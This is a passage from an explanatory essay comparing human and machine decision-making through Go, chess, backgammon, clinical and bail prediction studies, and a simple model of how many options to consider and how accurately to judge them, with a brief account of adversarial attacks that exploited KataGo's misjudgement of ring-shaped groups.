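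AlphaGo used a policy network, trained on human games, to estimate how likely a person was to play each move. David Silver, who led the project, told *Wired* that the estimate for move 37 was one in 10,000. A Go board has 361 points and 36 stones had already been played, so about 325 points were open. The chance of picking that point at random was about 30 times the network's estimate for a human player.

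AlphaGo's choice of this move depended on its judgement as well as on considering an option that people would miss. The part of AlphaGo that proposes candidate moves had ranked this one near the bottom. The program played it because its search still examined the move and its evaluation, which had improved through games against itself, favoured it. With the same candidates and poorer judgement, AlphaGo would have played something else.

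The one-in-10,000 figure is also an estimate of how often people would play the move, which may be much lower than how often they would think of it. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above an opposing stone, to press it down. This is called a shoulder hit, and professionals had learned to avoid playing it that high up because it tends to give the opponent too much secure territory below. A player who knew that rule could have noticed the move and dismissed it immediately. Lee later said that AlphaGo's play made him wonder whether the moves he knew were the right ones, which sounds more like doubt about his judgement than about his imagination.

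### Novel moves in professional Go

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021 to see how play changed after programs overtook people.

Like the chess researchers, they graded each move against a program's choice, but measured the difference in chances of winning instead of pawns. The program, KataGo, plays Go at a superhuman level and simulated 10,000 game patterns per decision. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move would win 55 per cent of the time and the professional's 52 per cent, the professional scores 97.

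Shin and colleagues measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. They considered only the first 60 moves and subtracted the number of the novel move from 60. A game with its first novel move at move 10 therefore scored 50, and one with its first at move 25 scored 35.

The quality of human Go players' moves barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and the two changes were connected. Before the programs, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

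Several checks suggest that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. Quality also rose among the 60 per cent or so of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. It rose between moves 21 and 50 too, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before. Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the database, as if they had been played before AlphaGo, hardly changed the rise in novelty. But the study compares two periods, so anything else that changed in professional Go around 2016 could have contributed.

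These results don't fit well with a simple version of the breadth view. For decades professionals played novel moves that were, on average, slightly worse than familiar ones. That changed only after players could check their ideas against a strong program. Perhaps the programs showed them better new moves, or perhaps players had always thought of such moves and now learned which were good. Game records don't show which explanation is right.

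### Teaching grandmasters new ideas

Schut and colleagues came closer to observing what players consider. They searched AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught successor to AlphaGo, for ideas that human chess lacks. AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for directions in this space of numbers that corresponded to the plans AlphaZero favoured, and called each direction a concept. They kept the concepts that helped another program choose moves and that contained information absent from a collection of human games.

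Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts. Next they studied AlphaZero's analysis of those positions, and finally they attempted new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Positions in each test |
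|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 positions before practising with AlphaZero's analysis and 24 of 52 after. The improvement is clear, but the experiment was small, and the fourth player solved only one more position than before. No comparison group practised without the analysis, and the later positions may have been easier. Still, players of this strength missed AlphaZero's move three times out of four at first.

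The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study also wrote down their thoughts, and these anonymized notes show both kinds of failure, missing an option and misjudging one. In one position, a player found AlphaZero's first move but missed a quiet queen move later in the plan, writing, "It didn't occur to me." In another, a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn move but rejected it because Black could bring a rook to defend an extra pawn. In AlphaZero's analysis, the rook was badly placed there and the attack continued.

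The second kind was common in the final test, where grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero weighs familiar considerations differently, putting less weight on material and more on space and active pieces. A player who overvalues material will reject a good sacrifice even after thinking of it.

### Unseen or rejected

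A surprising machine move may therefore be one that people had seen and undervalued. In the last of their experiments, Bilalić and colleagues showed three positions to 12 specialists in one opening. A standard pawn advance worked in the first. In the second, a bishop on a different square made the advance bad, as the players knew. In the third, the bishop stayed there but a knight had also moved, which made the advance good again. Four of the five grandmasters chose it, and everyone else failed. Most of the players mentioned the right plan but discarded it because they thought it was bad. Anyone who saw only their final moves might have concluded that they had never considered it.

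A record of the moves each player considered before choosing would show whether players overlook the engine's move or consider it and reject it. Suppose a grandmaster fails to play the engine's move in 60 of 100 positions. If the record includes that move in 20 of the 60, the grandmaster overlooked it in at most 40. The true number may be lower, since players don't report every idea they dismiss at a glance. Eye tracking would catch some of these unreported ideas.

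Telling players the engine's move would test the same point more directly. Asking about that move alone would suggest that it's good, so the experimenter should list it with several plausible wrong moves. Laboratory studies of how many options people generate are a simpler version of this test, without a superhuman program to supply the missing move.

Experimenters can control how many options a machine considers more easily than how many a person does. A program can generate extra candidates with little computation, and language models now produce many by answering the same question repeatedly. An experimenter could also remove candidates by restricting a chess engine to the moves a grandmaster had listed for each position. If the engine then played no better than the grandmaster, its usual advantage would come from moves missing from the list. If it still won easily, the grandmaster would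 have listed the right moves but judged them less well than the engine did.

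## The case that machines win by judging more accurately

A third view is that machines win because each of their judgements is more accurate. Its main support comes from contests between people and formulas, which psychologists have run since before the first electronic computers. For example, a psychologist and a formula might use the same test results to decide whether a patient is psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist has no time limit and only two answers to consider, so if the formula is right more often, it is better at judging the results.

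### Formulas against clinicians

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* collected about 20 early studies that compared human judgement with a fixed rule on questions such as who would do well in training or break parole. An experienced person weighed the facts in his head, while the rule combined them in a way a clerk could have carried out. The rule did at least as well in nearly every study. According to Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), by 1965 Meehl could point to only one study in which people had done better, and another psychologist disputed that result.

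In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled 136 studies comparing fixed rules with clinicians' judgement in medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies and the clinicians in 6 to 16 per cent, with the rest roughly tied. The clinicians' experience made little difference. Grove and Meehl had argued in 1996 that the few wins for clinicians were due partly to chance and partly to clinicians having more information than the rule.

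The rules had a modest lead, and they often only tied. Even a tie is surprising, because most of the rules were very simple. The usual kind, a linear model, multiplies each fact by a weight and adds the results.

Dawes explained the result by arguing that people are good at knowing which facts matter and at recording them, but bad at combining them. In one study he cites, expert doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, recorded features of each sample, and then rated how severe each case was overall. The ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a linear model that used the features recorded by the same doctors did predict survival.

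This is nearly the reverse of the breadth view. Dawes cited de Groot's chess research as an example of what people do well, because grandmasters know which moves to look at.

### A model of the judge

A linear model normally gets its weights from past outcomes, but Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, derived them from clinicians' judgements.

Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 patients from least to most psychotic, using the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a standard personality test, the MMPI. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a model from the 11 weights that came closest to reproducing that person's ratings. He set the weights without using the patients' actual diagnoses, then compared both the psychologist's ratings and the model's with those diagnoses.

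The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 25 of the 29 cases. Goldberg measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when a prediction is no use and 1 when it matches the outcome perfectly. The average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average model 0.31. When Goldberg built the models from only a tenth of the patients' profiles and tested them on the other nine-tenths, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72 per cent of the comparisons.

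A machine that copies a person's judgment can judge more accurately than that person, even though it has no extra information, because it leaves out the noise, the unwanted variation in how a person judges the same case.

Suppose an admissions officer has a sensible policy for scoring applicants. If he followed it exactly, his scores would correlate at 0.50 with how well the students later did. They would also have a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 4 points. In practice he gets tired or distracted, which adds a random error with a standard deviation of 3. Independent spreads combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so his actual scores have a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5. The random part tells us nothing about the students, and the correlation falls to

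0.50 × 4/5 = 0.40

Each applicant's score has a separate random error, so the gap between two scores has an error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. If the errors follow a bell curve and his policy would place two applicants 4 points apart, he will put them in the wrong order, by his own standards, about one time in six. A model that has learned his policy never makes this mistake, and its correlation is back at 0.50. It can learn the policy from his noisy scores because his errors are unrelated to the applicants' files, so they mostly cancel over several hundred cases.

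Real people also depart from their usual weights for good reasons. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects:

r(judge) = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

r(model) = G·Rₑ

Here Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the outcome, and Rₛ is how well a linear formula predicts the judge's estimates. G is how closely the two formulas' predictions agree. C is how closely the judge's departures from his own formula match the outcome's departures from the best one, so it measures insight that no linear formula captures.

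For the average psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The first part of the psychologist's accuracy is 0.77 times that, or 0.24, and the second part is about 0.05. Replacing the psychologist with the model therefore adds 0.07 by removing inconsistency, but loses 0.05 of real insight. The psychologists were right to think they saw things a simple formula would miss, but their inconsistency lowered their accuracy slightly more than this insight raised it.

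Averaging also removes noise. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists scored 0.35, better than the typical model, and modelling that average didn't improve it. The best single psychologist scored 0.39. A formula that Goldberg had derived earlier from actual diagnoses, which adds three of the test scales and subtracts two others, scored 0.44. Averaging across the 29 psychologists closed less than half of the gap between the typical psychologist and the formula, so noise was only part of the problem.

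### Do the weights matter?

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan tested one explanation for Goldberg's result, that a model does better than an expert because it captures the expert's policy without the noise. If so, the expert's weights should work better than arbitrary ones. For each of several data sets, they built 10,000 models with random weights, fixing only whether each fact counted for or against. They also tried giving every fact the same weight.

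| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

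Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights beat both every time. Weights matter little because formulas that count the same facts in the same direction tend to give similar results. For example, if X and Y are unrelated and equally variable, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at 0.80.

Using equal weights requires first putting the facts on a common scale. Dawes compares an applicant who has an entrance test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. If the standard deviation is 70 for test scores and 0.25 for grades, the first applicant leads by one standard deviation on the test but trails by 1.6 on grades, so equal weights favour the second. Few people could make that comparison reliably in their heads.

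In the fourth row, modelling the admissions committee raised the correlation by only 0.06, while switching to equal weights added another 0.23. These figures are uncertain because the committee's ratings were available for only 23 students, but they suggest that the committee's weights reduced its accuracy more than its inconsistency did. In the laboratory task, the experimenters deliberately used a nonlinear rule, and the linear models still beat the people who had practised it.

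Dawes knew of one published exception to the success of these models. When 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were right 74 per cent of the time and their models 72 per cent. Goldberg then rescaled the financial ratios so that a few extreme values no longer dominated, and 72 per cent of the models were more accurate than their officers. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80 per cent of the firms correctly, which was better than 31 of the 43 officers.

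Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth pooled five decades of such research in 2008, covering 249 tasks from 86 articles. People's judgements correlated with the truth at 0.56 on average, much better than those of Goldberg's psychologists, but replacing people with linear models of their own judgements still improved accuracy on average.

### Noise between people

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein made noise the subject of a 2021 book, *Noise*. They treat it as a source of error separate from bias, the average error across many judgements. When error is measured by its average square, the two add up simply:

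average squared error = bias² + noise²

A machine can be more biased than an expert and still be more accurate. Suppose an expert's estimates are 2 points too high on average and vary around that average with a standard deviation of 4. The expert's average squared error is 2² + 4² = 20. A formula that is always 3 points too high has more bias, but its average squared error is 3² = 9.

In one of the book's examples, underwriters at an insurance company set premiums for the same customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent. The book also reanalyses a survey in which 208 American federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 imaginary cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and sentences for the same case had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. About half of the variance arose because some judges were harsher overall,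 and the rest because judges disagreed about which cases were more serious. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes the same problem in real courts, where similar defendants fare very differently before different judges, and the same judge's treatment of cases changes from day to day.

A linear formula has no noise, since it always gives the same case the same answer. Language models, however, often answer the same question differently on different attempts.

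### Who should wait for trial in jail

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Mullainathan, Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and others, extended the comparison between people and formulas to the courts on a large scale. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home or must wait in jail for the trial. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court.

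Kleinberg and colleagues used about 750,000 bail decisions made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program on part of the data to predict defendants' risk of failing to appear in court from their current charge, criminal record and age. They then simulated a rule that released defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the safest. If the rule released as many people as the judges did, failures to appear would fall by up to 24.7 per cent. The rule could also keep failures at the existing level while jailing up to 41.9 per cent fewer people.

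The judges made their most obvious mistakes with high-risk defendants. They released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear.

These figures have a serious problem. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court. The program might recommend releasing many people whom the judges had jailed for good reasons that aren't in the file, such as a remark about leaving the state.

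The researchers' best answer used the differences between judges. A lenient judge might release 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge 80. Chance largely determined which judge a defendant got, so both judges see similar people. The program picks ten of the lenient judge's 90 to jail. Because the judge released all 90, we can count how many of the remaining 80 failed to appear and compare that with the number among the strict judge's 80. On this test, the program chose whom to jail better than the stricter judges did.

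The test only shows what happens when the program jails more people than a lenient judge does. The headline figures also require estimates for people whom every judge might have jailed, and the researchers based these on released defendants with similar records. Substantial gains remained under a range of assumptions about how much riskier the jailed defendants were than the released ones, but the exact percentages are much less certain than their decimal places imply.

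Critics also object that judges may be pursuing other aims. A judge might jail someone to prevent violence, or release a risky defendant because he supports a family. Such a release isn't necessarily a bad prediction. Comparing the judge and the program at the same release rate partly answers this objection, because the program can't win just by being more or less lenient overall. Kleinberg and colleagues also checked other outcomes and found that the program could reduce violent crime and racial disparities at the same time, but they couldn't check aims that nobody had recorded.

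Goldberg's method worked here as well. A model that predicted what the judges would do made better release decisions than the judges did. What the judges responded to in the courtroom that wasn't in the file seems, on balance, to have misled them. However, bail hearings often last only a few minutes, so this comparison doesn't rule out speed as an explanation as cleanly as the one with the psychologists did. The judges might make fewer errors if they had an hour for each case.

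Not every risk program is this accurate. COMPAS, a commercial tool that uses more than 130 variables, has informed decisions about over a million defendants, but *Psychological AI* reports that it predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience. A 2020 study by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found the same tie under the original conditions. On three other datasets, algorithms beat the workers, and the gap was especially large when the workers, like judges in most cases, got no immediate feedback on their predictions.

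### Backgammon with almost no search

In games we can directly control how much a program searches. Around 1990 Gerald Tesauro of IBM began work on TD-Gammon, a backgammon program whose strength came almost entirely from how accurately it judged positions. Searching deeply is hard in backgammon because there are 21 different dice rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so looking one turn further ahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400.

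TD-Gammon's neural network estimated each side's chances of winning from a given position. It began with random weights and learned by playing against itself, using a method called temporal-difference (TD) learning. After each move, the program compared its new estimate with the one from a move earlier and adjusted the network to bring the earlier estimate closer to the new one. At the end of the game, it used the actual result in place of the new estimate.

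The first version evaluated the position that each legal play would produce and chose the best, without looking further ahead. After 300,000 practice games, it lost to some of the world's top players by only 13 points over 51 games. A later version, which had played 1.5 million practice games and also considered the opponent's replies, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

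Forty games is a small sample in a game with dice, and a narrow loss isn't superhuman play. But the program had matched the best human players while barely searching, so it can't have won its games by calculating further ahead than they did, although speed had helped in training.

TD-Gammon also changed how people play. With certain opening rolls, experts had long preferred to place a single piece on a valuable point, hoping that the opponent wouldn't hit it. TD-Gammon moved one of its rearmost pieces instead. Long series of simulated games supported its choice, and most tournament players adopted it. Players already knew both moves, but the program judged them more accurately. Chess networks that choose moves without search are a more recent test of the same idea.

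### A chess game on three boards

TD-Gammon's human opponents could still look ahead as far as they liked. O'Connor, Hoag and colleagues (2026) tested evaluation more cleanly in *Temporal-Difference Learning for Dragonchess* by having programs play each other at the same search depth.

Gary Gygax, co-creator of *Dungeons & Dragons*, published Dragonchess in 1985. Players use three stacked boards of 96 squares each, representing the sky, the land and the underworld. A dragon in the sky can capture pieces on the land without moving, and a basilisk in the underworld can freeze them. Ordinary chess knowledge carries over badly, so the researchers couldn't use a good evaluation from an existing chess engine.

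Each program looked two moves ahead, its own and the opponent's reply, and only the evaluation differed. The simplest added up default values for the pieces. Another used values that Edward Jackman had recommended for this game. A third used 14 piece values that the researchers had evolved by trying many variations and keeping the more successful ones. The fourth learned by temporal differences over 22,000 games against itself. Its evaluation was a linear model, much like those of Meehl and Dawes:

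V(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + w₄₀f₄₀(s)

where s is the position, each f is a feature such as the number of frozen pieces, and each w is the weight that the program has learned for it. After a move, the error in the previous estimate is V(new position) − V(old position), and the program adjusts the weights to reduce it.

Every pair of programs played 1,000 games. Leaving out draws, the evolved evaluation won 76 per cent of its games against the default values, and the learned one won 56 per cent. Jackman's values did no better than the defaults. The two adapted evaluations were almost exactly even, with the learned one winning 50.3 per cent. Overall, the evolved evaluation was rated 1678, the learned one 1653 and the defaults 1595. By the Elo formula, the evolved evaluation's 83-point lead over the defaults corresponds to a score of about 62 out of 100 games.

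Better evaluation alone therefore makes a program stronger, even when it searches no deeper and considers no additional moves. The gain might be smaller with a deeper search, which could correct some of the weaker evaluations' mistakes. It might also be smaller if the programs had equal time instead of equal depth, since 40 features take longer to compute than a simple count of pieces. No people took part, so the experiment can't measure how much of a machine's lead over people comes from evaluation.

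### Accurate on average

The Veterans Administration hospital in Ann Arbor once used Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis. According to Dawes, the hospital stopped using it because it made obvious errors. That may have been a mistake, because the formula was more accurate overall than any of the 29 psychologists it was compared with. The staff were right, though, that a method can be better on average and still get some cases wrong that any sensible person would get right.

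Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts, correctly most weeks, that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. If the professor breaks his leg, anyone who hears about it knows that he'll stay at home, but the formula doesn't account for the injury. Meehl accepted that people should overrule the formula in such cases. The danger is that they will overrule it too often, and in Goldberg's data the psychologists' departures from their own formulas did slightly more harm than good.

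Go programs evaluate positions in a far more sophisticated way, but they can fail similarly. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to grade professional moves. The attacking program eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was so bad at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. It won by steering the game into strange positions in which KataGo rated a large ring-shaped group of its own stones as safe when the group was about to be captured. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

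The attacker still won most games when KataGo searched with far more computation than it needed to outplay professionals. Speed couldn't make up for an evaluation that was wrong, with high confidence, about what decided the game.

Such positions almost never come up in professional games or in KataGo's games against itself, so they hardly affect its average accuracy, and Shin and colleagues' grades are probably sound. But an opponent looking for a weak spot can make the rare position come up every time.

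KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that repair and two others, one that repeatedly trained the program against new attackers and one that used a different type of neural network. Some of the repairs stopped known attacks, but when the researchers trained fresh attackers against each repaired program, all three lost again, mostly to new versions of the same trick.

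## How the number of options and the accuracy of judgement combine

More options help only if the decision maker can tell which ones are good, and accurate judgement is of little use when there is only one option. A simple model shows how the two combine.

Suppose a baker is choosing a site for a new shop. The yearly profits the available sites would make follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of £10,000. She can't see these profits in advance, so she forms an impression of each site and rents the one that impresses her most. As with Goldberg's psychologists, the accuracy of her judgement is a correlation, here between her impressions and the true profits. It is written ρ (rho).

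A site that impresses her by 2 standard deviations more than average will, on average, be only 2ρ standard deviations more profitable, because part of a very good impression is usually luck. The site she rents is therefore worth ρ times her highest impression, on average. If she looks at n sites, her highest impression averages m(n), the expected maximum of n random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of her choice is

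ρ · m(n)

| Options (n) | m(n) | Value at ρ = 0.2 | Value at ρ = 0.5 | Value at ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 1.23 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.41 | 1.02 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 2.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.62 | 2.59 |

With three sites and a ρ of 0.8, the baker can expect £6,800 a year more than an average site would bring. A rival with a ρ of 0.2 can expect only £6,500 more, even after looking at a thousand sites.

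More options bring diminishing returns. Going from 3 sites to 30 raises m(n) by 1.20, but going from 100 to 1,000 raises it by only 0.73. The gain also depends on the judge's accuracy, so the step from 3 to 30 is worth £9,600 to the baker but only £2,400 to her rival. Because ρ can't exceed 1, perfect judgement would improve the baker's result by only a quarter, so she should look at more sites, while her rival, who already has plenty, should learn to judge them better.

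The formula has long been used in the theory of selection. In 1946 the psychologist Hubert Brogden showed that a hiring test delivers a fraction of the gain an employer would get with perfect foresight, and that this fraction equals the correlation between the test and later job performance. In the model, the fraction is ρ·m(n) divided by m(n), which is ρ. Animal breeders use almost the same formula, but they divide by the number of years per generation, so the result also depends on speed. Suppose a breeder can judge bulls at an accuracy of 0.9 by waiting six years for their daughters' milk records, or at 0.7 by using a DNA test and breeding after two and a half years. If the breeder selects equally strictly either way, the DNA test gives nearly twice as much progress per year, even though it is less accurate.

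### Dividing a fixed amount of time

The baker's time also limits her. Suppose a day at a site gives her an estimate of its profit that is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of £10,000, as large as the real spread between sites. Errors on different days are unrelated, so they partly cancel when she averages them. She has T days and divides them equally among n sites. In units of £10,000, her estimate for each site then has an error variance of n/T. The true profits have a variance of 1, so the estimates have a variance of 1 + n/T, and

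ρ = 1 / √(1 + n/T)

Each site she adds raises m(n) but lowers ρ. With ten days, three sites would give her an expected value of 0.74, and a hundred would give 0.76. The best number is 13, which gives 1.10, but the exact number hardly matters, since anything from 10 to 17 gives at least 1.08.

| Days (T) | Best number of sites | Accuracy (ρ) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 0.66 | 1.10 |
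| 100 | about 50 | 0.82 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | about 280 | 0.88 | 2.52 |

These numbers are only illustrative, since they depend on the assumed size of the errors and on dividing the time equally among sites. A sensible baker would visit every site briefly and then return to the promising ones, as chess engines do with moves. In this example, a baker with ten times as long should look at four to six times as many sites and also spend longer on each. Working ten times as fast would have the same effect, so an increase in speed alone would let her consider more options and judge each one more accurately.

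In the model, some kinds of speed and accuracy are also interchangeable. If the baker halved the random error of a day's visit, its variance would fall to a quarter. This would have the same effect as giving her four times as many days, so nobody could tell from her choice of site which improvement she had made.

This works only for errors that cancel out. Suppose the baker also overrates some sites, perhaps those on sunny streets, and repeats the mistake at every visit. If these lasting errors are as large as the real differences between sites, her ρ cannot exceed 0.71, however long she looks. With 100 days, her best expected value falls from 1.84 to 1.45. She could make up the loss by examining several hundred sites, but that would take about six and a half times as many days. KataGo's misjudgement of ring-shaped groups was also a lasting error. Its opponent kept steering the game towards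 such groups, so extra search helped KataGo even less than it would help the baker.

### The winner usually disappoints

If the baker takes her estimates at face value, the site she picks will probably earn less than she expects. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is right on average. In their simplest example, three projects are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so whoever chooses that project will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. The disappointment is smaller when the true values are further apart. This finding still held after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of their simulated figures.

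In the ten-day example, the best of 13 sites looks £25,300 better than average and turns out to be £11,000 better. If the baker hurries through 100 sites instead, the best one looks £83,200 better than average but turns out to be only £7,600 better. She makes a worse choice, even though its estimated advantage has more than tripled. Someone who relies on their own estimates can therefore think that considering more options is helping when it is making their choices worse.

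The remedy is to reduce each estimate according to how unreliable it is. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, mentions that Smith and Winkler did this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which treats the options as members of a group and pulls each estimate towards the group's average. For the baker, this means multiplying the estimate's distance from the average by ρ². With 13 sites, ρ² is 0.43, which reduces £25,300 to the correct £11,000.

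The correction can change which option looks best, but only if some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose one site looks £30,000 better than average after a glance and another looks £15,000 better after several days of study. If ρ² is 0.25 for the glance and 0.67 for the long study, the corrected estimates are £7,500 and about £10,000, so the baker should take the second site. Unfamiliar options are often like the first site, because people have had less chance to find out what is wrong with them. This may partly explain why, before professional Go players could check their moves with strong programs, their novel moves were slightly worse than their other moves.

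### When the first idea is the best one

The model assumes that the options are equally good on average and unrelated to each other, and neither assumption is very realistic. Thirty variations on one plan, for example, tend to succeed or fail together. If their values correlate at 0.75, a perfect judge gains no more from choosing among them than from choosing among four unrelated options.

Experts also don't think of options in random order. In *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995) had players think aloud while choosing moves, and found that the first moves the players considered were much better than random legal ones. Klein's recognition-primed model predicts this result, but the test is fairly easy to pass because most legal moves in a chess position are poor.

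In *Take The First*, Johnson and Raab (2003) showed 85 young handball players scenes from matches, freezing the video when the attacker had to act. The players immediately said what they would do, then listed other options and finally chose the one they thought best. On average, their first options were better than their second, and quality kept falling further down the list. Johnson and Raab proposed that experienced players do well by taking one of the first options that occur to them, a rule they called Take-the-First.

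Whether a player should stop at the first option depends on how well the player can judge the second. Suppose first options are on average one standard deviation better than second options, so a player who always takes the first gets an expected value of 1, measured from the average second option. Another player considers both and chooses whichever looks better. If this player judges options of each kind with a ρ of 0.8, the expected value rises to 1.10. With a ρ of 0.5 it falls to 0.90, because the player too often gives up a good first option for a worse one that looks better. A player who correctly allowed for the order in which the options came to mind would do better than always taking the first even with a ρ of 0.5, but only by 0.03. An extra option can therefore make a decision worse, which cannot happen in the simple model if the time spent on each option stays the same.

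Another handball study, *When to blink and when to think*, found that, among 54 players, those who preferred intuition to deliberation made faster and better choices. The experts were also the most intuitive, so the study can't show that a weaker player would improve by thinking less.

Chess can be studied more closely because engines and grandmasters can grade every option. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) tested 34 players, including some grandmasters. For each position, the players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list other candidates, and four minutes to calculate and make a final choice. They listed about three moves on average, and the quality of the moves fell from the first to the third, as it did in handball.

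Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the experiment with 92 weaker club players, whose ratings averaged a little under 2000. The players listed 2.2 moves per position and chose their first move only 37 per cent of the time. First moves were rated slightly higher than later ones, but the difference could have been chance. Raab and colleagues conclude that Take-the-First becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill.

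They had also predicted that stronger players would list fewer moves, but they listed more. In the two tactical positions, which called for concrete calculation, the correlation between the number of moves and players' ratings was between 0.25 and 0.46, depending on the type of rating. This fits the model, in which extra options are worth more to a better judge, though strong players may simply be able to think of more moves in 45 seconds. The experts also did a little better with more time, averaging 2.32 for the 15-second choices and 2.93 for those without time pressure, but Raab and colleagues found no significant effect. The test was online and had only four positions, so neither result is very secure.

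### Good ideas that never come up

Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma studied how many good options people miss. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) describes six years of this work, and *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987) reports the main experiments in a journal article.

In the best-known experiment, students imagined they were representatives on a committee trying to solve the university's parking shortage. They had unlimited time to write down every action that came to mind, good or bad. The researchers pooled the answers, merged the duplicates and had other people rate the resulting actions out of 100.

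The typical student listed 11.2 actions, of which about 2.5 scored above 45, the researchers' threshold for a serious candidate. The pooled list contained 25 such actions, and it was still incomplete, since more students would have added more ideas.

In a follow-up, one group could earn up to a dollar for each good action and another earned 50 cents for any action, but both did about as well as students who earned nothing extra. After finishing, the students typically guessed that they had missed about three good actions, when they had missed over 20.

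Students don't seem to have missed options because they lacked knowledge. Only 10 per cent suggested painting parking lines closer together to fit in more small cars, though everyone is familiar with the idea of squeezing more into a fixed space. Pairs who discussed the problem did no better than one person working alone, but combining the lists of two people who had worked separately did improve the result.

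If the university needed only one action, these omissions matter less than they seem to, because only the best idea on each list counts. The second-best action, building a multi-storey car park, scored 77.5, and 63 per cent of students listed it, probably because the student newspaper had been discussing it. Most students therefore had an option at least three-quarters as good as the best one, even though they had missed about nine-tenths of the good ones. But only 7 per cent thought of the best action, improving the campus trolley and bus services. If students' ideas are independent, it would take ten students' lists to have an even chance of including it.

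Gettys's group also tested a machine remedy. In 1979 they told people one or three courses that a student had taken and asked them to list the student's possible majors. These were hypotheses rather than actions, but thinking of possibilities is a similar task in both cases. Undergraduates' lists had a 48 per cent chance of including the true major, and lists from the university's curriculum advisers had a 51 per cent chance. A complete list of the reasonably likely majors would have had a 91 per cent chance.

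The researchers then showed people suggestions from a computer that had stored and combined other people's answers for each course. This raised the figures to 57 per cent for the undergraduates and 60 per cent for the advisers. The ideas that people added were worth less than one percentage point, so the computer's suggestions alone would have done almost as well. Using only other people's answers, this very simple program produced a wider range of options than the experts did.

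### How both findings can be true

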